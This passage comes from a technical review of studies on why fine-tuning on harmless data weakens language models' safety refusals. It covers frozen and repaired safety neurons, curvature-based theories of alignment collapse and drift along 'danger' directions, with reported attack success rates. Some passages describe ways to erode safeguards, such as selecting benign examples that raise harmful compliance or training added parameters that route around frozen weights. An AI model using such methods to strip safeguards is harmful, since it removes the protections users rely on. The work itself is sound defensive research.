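In the first case, the researchers froze a weight that doesn't matter, and fine-tuning reduced the one that does. In the second, as in the four-weight model, only the pull towards answering has grown. In the third, w is still 2, but changes in earlier layers have reduced h from 1 to 0.3, so the score falls from 2 to 0.6, below the threshold of 1.

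Choosing a better set of weights to freeze cannot solve the whole problem, because safety can erode even when every original weight stays fixed. Some forms of fine-tuning save compute by training only added parameters. LLaMA-Adapter inserts small trainable modules into the model, while prefix tuning adds learned vectors to the input of each layer. Li and Kim report that GPT-4 gave the worst harmfulness rating to 0.3% of Llama 2's answers to HEx-PHI before training on Alpaca, 26.4% after training with LLaMA-Adapter and 24.8% after prefix tuning, compared with 16.1% after full fine-tuning.

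Li and Kim use this comparison to argue that their method does more than limit how much of the model can change. The comparison is also strong evidence against relying on frozen weights alone. The added parts must have changed the inputs to the original weights, created a competing signal, or both.

Poppi and colleagues tested directly whether harmful training could work through other weights. They froze the weights that their earlier search had found to be common to five languages, about 9% of Qwen2 7B, then repeated the harmful training and the search. The new set included none of the frozen weights, which was guaranteed because the search gives any unchanged weight a score of zero.

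In the more informative behavioural test, copying the new set's values into the original model raised the share of harmful answers in English from 0% to 30.5%, compared with 31.7% for the old set. In Chinese the figures were 16.2% and 20.0%. Changing other weights can therefore have much the same harmful effect. But the new set was about twice as large, so each of its weights may have contributed less. Poppi and colleagues also tested only the copied weights, not the whole model trained with the freeze, so their experiment does not show how much protection the freeze gave.

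After the freeze, 99.9% of the weights in each language's set were common to all five languages, up from 46%. Poppi and colleagues think this is because few safety-related weights were left to find. Another possibility is that few of the unfrozen weights changed at all, so each language's set had to contain the same ones.

*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives indirect evidence for changed inputs. The researchers scaled the weights of one layer at a time to find the layer where this changed refusals most, which was layer 13 in Llama 3.1 8B. They used that layer's activations to rank harmless Alpaca examples by how much closer they were to harmful answers than to refusals. Training on the 1,000 highest-ranked examples raised ASR on HarmBench from 3.5% to 39%, while training on 1,000 random ones raised it to 18.5%. Many of the highest-ranked examples had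 long answers written as lists of points, quite unlike a short refusal.

Training on the highest-ranked examples also shifted the model's activations for harmful requests at layer 13, while training on the lowest-ranked ones barely changed them. This kind of shift would reduce h. But the researchers didn't freeze any weights, so changes to the layer's own weights could also have caused the shift.

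An experiment could test whether fine-tuning weakens refusals by changing the inputs to frozen safety neurons or by bypassing those neurons. Researchers would freeze a model's safety neurons, fine-tune the rest of the model until refusals weakened, and then replace the inputs to those neurons with the ones they receive in the original model. If refusals returned, changed inputs would be the main problem. If the neurons responded as before but the model still complied with harmful requests, the harmful behaviour would be bypassing them.

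### Repairing neurons after fine-tuning

Restoring a neuron after fine-tuning differs from freezing it from the start in two ways. If the neuron is frozen, the other weights can adapt around it during training, but they can't adapt to a repair made after training ends. Researchers who repair afterward can also choose what to restore by looking at what changed. These differences may explain why NLSR and the restoration method of Yang and colleagues worked well even though freezing often does not.

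Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose a more selective repair in *Fine-Grained Safety Neurons with Training-Free Continual Projection*. They score each neuron by multiplying the sum of its incoming weights by its average activation, then select the neurons that score highest on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones. They use a looser cut-off in layers about a third of the way through the model, where safety training has most changed how the model separates the two kinds of prompt.

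The method then multiplies the LoRA update by the same kind of matrix that Safe LoRA uses, but only for the selected neurons. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o scored harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 10, and the ASR comes from a keyword search.

| Method | Share edited (%) | Harmfulness after Alpaca | ASR after Alpaca (%) | Harmfulness after GSM8K | ASR after GSM8K (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
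|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, no repair | 0 | 2.94 | 55 | 3.95 | 58 | 54.2 |
| Safe LoRA | 10 | 1.55 | 30 | 2.18 | 57 | 52.2 |
| Selection with Wanda | 7–8 | 1.79 | 30 | 3.28 | 65 | 52.6 |
| Han and colleagues | 5 | 1.02 | 14 | 1.94 | 45 | 53.2 |

The repair clearly made the model safer and edited fewer weights than the alternatives. Whether it preserved a gain in mathematics is less certain, because the comparison omits the model's accuracy before fine-tuning. Li and Kim measured 75.6% accuracy for the unmodified Llama 3 8B Instruct. Their test may have used different prompts, but the fine-tuned model's 54.2% could be a loss rather than a gain. The multiplication may also shrink the selected part of the update almost to nothing, as it may in Safe LoRA. Comparing the repair with deleting that part would show whether the safety direction contributes anything.

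Han and colleagues also added types of harm one at a time, each time repairing only the neurons they had not already repaired. The number of new neurons fell as they went on, and terrorism required changes to only 0.75% of the parameters. If the full set for terrorism contained about 5% of the parameters, as in the main experiment, about 85% of it had already been repaired for other harms. This suggests considerable overlap between types of harm. But as with Wanda, part of the score depends only on the weights, which would produce some overlap by itself.

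### Comparing defences at equal task gain

Small differences between defences are hard to interpret because the random seed alone changed ASR by up to nine points in Fraser and colleagues' experiments. Many of the differences between freezing methods are smaller than that, and Li and Kim report only one figure for each setting.

The choice of test can reverse a conclusion about safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions from four sources. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original model on the questions from SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of clearly malicious questions from BeaverTails. The results also depended on the judge. When Llama 3.2 1B was trained on Alpaca, the number of answers one judge rated harmful fell from the first epoch to the last, while the number another judge rated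 compliant rose. Both judges may have been right, because a model can comply with a request without giving a harmful answer.

Li and Kim's results contain a similar conflict. They froze 0.4% of Llama 2 using Zhao and colleagues' method, then trained it on Alpaca. Compared with the model trained with nothing frozen, it gave fewer unsafe answers on HEx-PHI (13.3% against 18.4%) but more on AdvBench (4.2% against 2.7%), with the same judge scoring both.

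A defence can also look effective because it keeps a model coherent. The one-letter answers that the judge mislabelled came from models trained on tasks with very short answers. After Qwen3 4B was trained on multiple-choice science questions, the judge marked 48.7% of its answers to harmful requests unsafe, up from 27.0%. Safe LoRA lowered this to 5.8% with nearly the same accuracy, but it also made the answers more coherent. Some of the apparent safety gain may therefore have come from the judge being able to assess the answers properly. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring coherence alongside safety for this reason.

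They also argue that researchers should choose training settings by performance on the new task. Suppose ordinary training raises a model's accuracy on that task from 20% to 30% and its ASR from 2% to 18%. With some weights frozen, the same training raises accuracy to only 25% and ASR to 10%. Ordinary training might also give an ASR of 10% if it stopped when accuracy reached 25%. In that case, the freeze would have limited the rise in ASR only by making the model learn less.

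By this standard, Zhao and colleagues' experiment is more convincing than the freezing tests. With their method, Llama 2's ASR was 26% instead of 41%, while its mathematics accuracy was almost the same (26.2% with the method and 26.5% without). Mistral showed the same pattern with a larger difference in ASR. It is still unclear whether the result would hold across several seeds and with a judge that does more than search for keywords.

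## How fine-tuning outside the safety directions can still weaken safety

Fine-tuning on 100 harmless, everyday examples can end most of a model's refusals. This is surprising if refusals depend on only a few directions among the model's weights, because a random update would barely change the weights along those directions. In a model with 7 billion weights, such an update would put about one part in 70 million of its squared length into any 100 directions chosen beforehand. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that an update can start outside the sensitive directions and bend into them as training continues.

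### Curvature and Fisher information

A loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape whose coordinates are the weights. The slope is how fast the height changes as the weights move, and the curvature is how fast the slope changes. The slope is zero on the floor of a long valley, but the curvature is high across the valley and low along it. If the curvature across the valley is 200, a step of 0.1 across it raises the loss by ½ × 200 × 0.1² = 1. If the curvature along the floor is 0.02, a step of the same length along it raises the loss by only 0.0001.

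The safety loss in this argument is the distance (KL divergence) between the original model's probabilities for answers to safety prompts and the fine-tuned model's. It is zero before fine-tuning. For small changes it is approximately

safety loss ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

where Δ is the list of weight changes and F is the Fisher information matrix. To compute F, take an answer the model might give, find the gradient s of its log-probability, and average the matrix s sᵀ over many prompts and answers. F therefore has high curvature in directions where a small movement changes the model's answers a lot. The sensitive directions are the d directions in which its curvature is highest.

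### How the path bends

The argument needs three conditions, which Springer and colleagues together call the Alignment Instability Condition. Almost all of the safety curvature must lie in the d sensitive directions, each with curvature of at least λ. The new task's gradient, g, must initially have almost no component in those directions (at most ε). The curvature of the task loss must then turn the fine-tuning path towards them.

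The last condition concerns how the gradient changes as the weights move. If H is the matrix of the task loss's curvatures, the position after a short training time t is

Δ ≈ −t g + (t²/2) H g

The term −t g has no component in the sensitive directions, but H g may have one. The theorem assumes that this component, weighted by the square root of the safety curvature, has length at least γ. The distance moved in the sensitive directions then grows as t². The safety loss depends on the square of that distance, so it grows at least in proportion to γ²t⁴. If the first gradient g also had a component in these directions, the distance would grow as t and the loss as t².

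The theorem also assumes that both losses are smooth and that the original model already gives the ideal safety answers, although an appendix replaces the second assumption with a weaker one. It treats training as following the exact task gradient in infinitely small steps, whereas real training uses random batches, finite steps and usually an optimiser that rescales the gradient. The law holds only for a limited period early in training. Unless ε is zero, the direct movement εt is larger than the bending term until t reaches about 2ε/γ, and later the approximation breaks down.

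### A model with two weights

Two weights, x and y, are enough to reproduce the effect. Let the losses be

task loss = −a x + c x y

safety loss = (k/2) y²

Only y affects safety. Terms like cxy are common in a layered network because the effect of changing one weight depends on the weights in earlier layers.

Gradient descent moves x at the rate a − cy and y at the rate −cx. Both weights start at zero, so the first step is purely along x. Once x has grown to about at, y starts to move at the rate −cat, which gives

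y ≈ −(ac/2) t²

safety loss ≈ (k a² c² / 8) t⁴

With a = 1, c = 0.2 and k = 200, the safety loss is t⁴. Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the loss by 16, for example from 1 at t = 1 to 16 at t = 2.

Holding y at zero throughout training would stop the drift completely, and x could still grow and reduce the task loss. The argument is therefore a reason not to rely on checking only that the first update avoids the sensitive directions. It does not by itself explain why a model can lose its refusals when developers freeze its safety weights throughout training.

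Strict freezing could fail if the sensitive direction turns as x changes. Suppose the safety loss is (k/2)(y − bx²)², which is lowest along the curve y = bx². The slope and curvature of the loss at the starting point are the same for every b, so measuring F there cannot show whether the curve bends.

| Safe valley | b | Safety loss, both weights free | Safety loss, y held at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
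| Straight | 0 | t⁴ | 0 |
| Bends away from the path | 0.1 | 4t⁴ | t⁴ |
| Bends with the path | −0.1 | almost 0 | t⁴ |

In the last row, freezing y causes the damage because x keeps changing while y can't adjust to stay on the valley floor. Springer and colleagues acknowledge that sensitive directions rotate and say that a projection would have to track them continuously.

In the last row, all three conditions hold but the safety loss hardly rises, so the fourth-power law must also need something more. The proof subtracts an error term proportional to t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small, so the guaranteed minimum can fall below zero. An appendix on rotation adds the condition that the bending must outweigh the rotation, but it keeps the t³ term.

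Real freezing has two further weaknesses. A sensitive direction usually combines many weights, so freezing some of them does not hold the direction still. And as the earlier example with w, h and t showed, the inputs to frozen weights can change. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, start from the change in a layer's output before its nonlinear function:

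change = W₀Δh + ΔW h₀ + ΔW Δh

If fine-tuning changes a linear layer's weights from W₀ to W₀ + ΔW and its input activations from h₀ to h₀ + Δh, the layer's output changes by ΔWh₀ + W₀Δh + ΔWΔh. Freezing the layer makes ΔW zero but leaves W₀Δh. Projecting updates so that ΔWh₀ is zero leaves both W₀Δh and ΔWΔh. Peng and colleagues omit ΔWΔh because they treat it as small, but it is the product of two changes and can matter once both have grown. In their tests on four models, limiting changes to both weights and activations led to fewer harmful answers than limiting either alone.

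### What the experiments measured

Springer and colleagues first checked whether safety curvature is concentrated. They compressed the gradients from 100 safe answers to 4,096 numbers each, used them to estimate F for each weight matrix, and found a few large eigenvalues followed by a steep drop. Some concentration was guaranteed, because 100 answers can produce at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues out of 4,096.

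They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets. A judge model rated answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B, full | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | Qwen3 1.7B, full | Qwen3 1.7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.77 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Alpaca, random 100 | 1.76 | 1.31 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| GSM8K, random 100 | 1.38 | 1.10 | 3.42 | 3.63 |
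| Alpaca, riskiest 100 | 3.70 | 1.18 | 3.68 | 3.15 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.82 | 4.71 | 3.78 | 3.94 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.65 | 2.46 | 3.86 | 3.92 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.51 | 4.89 | 3.98 | 4.55 |

For each run, Springer and colleagues calculated an overlap score, uᵀFu, where u is the compressed weight change. After full fine-tuning, the scores for bad advice and openly harmful answers were clearly higher than those for the harmless datasets. The score did not flag the riskiest Alpaca examples, which earlier researchers had picked because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, which would make the original F a poor guide.

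These results don't test the fourth-power law. A high score means that an update ended up in the sensitive directions, but it could have curved into them during training or pointed toward them from the start. The researchers did not measure γ or how the safety loss grew over time. The results also don't support their claim that degradation is unavoidable, since LoRA training on summaries or mathematics changed Llama's score only from 1.11 to 1.10.

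### Recognising harm without refusing

Guo and colleagues locate the damage from harmless fine-tuning near the model's output. In their account, the model already represents harm internally, and safety training connects those representations to a refusal. The fine-tuning leaves the representations in place but disrupts that connection.

They measured sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of F, in each weight matrix, using 100 harmful prompts with refusals and 100 science questions with correct answers. Extra safety training had lowered sharpness on the harmful prompts about 100-fold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in the final layer's MLP down matrix, compared with 1.2-fold for the science questions.

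This sharpening could be a result of lost refusals rather than their cause. Guo and colleagues used fixed refusals as the answers when estimating F, and the gradient for a fixed answer grows as the model becomes less likely to give it. In a simple choice between refusing and complying, the squared gradient is (1 − p)², where p is the probability of refusing, so it grows 100-fold when p falls from 0.99 to 0.90. The same effect would make a model look flatter after training on similar refusals. It does not explain why sharpness fell in the middle layers while refusals were weakening, so where sharpness rose is better evidence than how much it rose.

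Results from an optimiser that seeks flat regions of the loss give some support for a causal role. For Llama 3.1 8B with 10,000 extra safety examples, it lowered the ASR after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples from 59.6% to 42.1%. But it also preserved more of the model's general knowledge, so it may have lowered the ASR simply by changing the model less.

Starting each answer with an apology lowered the same model's ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the model still recognises harm. But a model might refuse after almost any apology, so the natural control is to start answers to harmless requests with the same apology.

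Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained linear classifiers on the activations of eight chat models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied the classifiers unchanged to 138 versions of those models fine-tuned on harmless data. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests had risen by at least 10 percentage points.

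At the last token of the request, the classifiers separated the two kinds of request as well as before in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful ones. But at the last token the model reads before answering, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original value in versions with weakened refusals and 87% in the others. Versions whose compliance had risen more tended to retain less separation (rank correlation −0.87).

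Part of this loss is unrelated to safety, because a classifier for request length also lost accuracy at that token. On requests from other collections, versions with weakened refusals kept only 84% of the separation even at the end of the request. The results make it unlikely that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals mainly by erasing the model's ability to recognise harm, though Cao and colleagues do not claim that the change causes the loss of refusals.

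The results fit less well with damage confined to late MLP layers. In five of the eight models, the separation had already shrunk halfway through the layers. Of the 84 versions with weakened refusals, 66 came from LoRA training that changed only attention weights, so refusals can weaken without any change to the MLP weights. In a subset of 46 versions, most of them trained in this way, the MLP outputs had also lost much of their separation. The unchanged MLPs must have been receiving different inputs, which is the W₀Δh term. Guo and colleagues let every weight change in their main experiments, so different kinds of training may disrupt refusal in different parts of the model.

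### Drift during training

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how far each model's weights moved along two "danger" directions and a safety direction at regular points during harmless fine-tuning. They made the danger directions by fine-tuning the model on unsafe answers from two collections, and the safety direction by DPO on safety preferences. Moving the weights along a danger direction made the model's answers less safe.

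Training Qwen3 8B on 5,000 examples from Dolly moved the weights quickly along both danger directions at first, while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the score dropped below 1. Movement along the safety direction stayed near zero. Two other models also drifted along the danger directions, though the late drop in the safety score was less distinct in Llama 3.1 8B trained on Alpaca.

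The danger directions may partly reflect supervised fine-tuning in general. Wang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning for both the danger directions and the harmless runs, but DPO for the safety direction. Altaf found that updates from unrelated data share directions, so the danger directions and harmless runs might overlap because of the shared training method. Testing this would require a direction from supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, which Wang and colleagues did not include.

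They also scored individual training examples. For each one, they calculated the update from one training step and scaled it to the same length in every weight matrix. The score is the update's component along a danger direction minus its component along the safety direction, summed over all matrices. They ranked the examples by score and trained separate models on five groups of 1,000. For Qwen3 8B trained on Dolly examples, the ASR from the riskiest group to the least risky was 71.3%, 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6%. The order based on Qwen's scores also held for Llama 3.1 8B, where the ASR fell from 79.6% to 28.0%.

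Some property of the examples therefore affects the risk, even when none of them is openly harmful. The danger component accounted for most of the effect. The attack success rate fell from group to group in 10 of 12 settings, but this was partly because the researchers sometimes chose a different starting checkpoint when the most sensitive one ranked the groups poorly.

The results depended heavily on the starting point. For danger directions, they calculated the updates from a checkpoint late in an earlier fine-tuning run, where safety was changing fastest. With a less sensitive starting point, the attack success rate for the riskiest Qwen group dropped from 71.3% to 38.4%. This agrees with Springer and colleagues' point that measurements at the start of training can miss directions that become dangerous later.

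### Telling the accounts apart

These accounts could all be partly right, since a bend in the path through the weights could disturb the route to refusal. They differ on how the movement begins. If the path bends into the sensitive directions, doubling the training time early on should multiply the distance travelled along them by four and the safety loss by 16. If training moves the weights along those directions from the start, the factors should be two and four. Wang and colleagues' curves rise at once and then slow down, which looks more like direct movement. But their danger directions are not the sensitive directions of F, so the two results don't contradict each other.

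A sudden collapse in refusals cannot settle the question, because it can happen even when the underlying change is steady. Suppose a model refuses each request as long as that request's margin is above zero, the margins start between 3 and 5, and training lowers all of them by 1 every 100 steps. The model then refuses everything for 300 steps and nothing after 500. Cao and colleagues saw a similar delay in runs that ended with weakened refusals. After 25 of 200 steps, the separation before the answer had fallen to 50% of its original value, close to the final 45%, but compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points.

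To test the fourth-power law, researchers could train with plain gradient descent at a constant learning rate and save many early checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they would measure the KL divergence from the original model on harmful prompts and the distance moved in the sensitive directions of F, then recalculate F to see how fast those directions turn. They could then compare two more fine-tuning runs, one with the original directions blocked throughout and one with the updated directions blocked, to see whether the turning matters for safety.

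The accounts also differ on which weights are involved. Springer and colleagues found that overlap with the sensitive directions was generally highest in the query and key matrices of attention, while Guo and colleagues found the clearest sharpening in the last MLP layer. Copying original weights back into a fully fine-tuned model could help settle this. If restoring the late MLP layers alone brought back refusals, the damage would lie mainly there. If bringing back refusals required restoring earlier attention weights, the late layers would mostly be responding to changed inputs.
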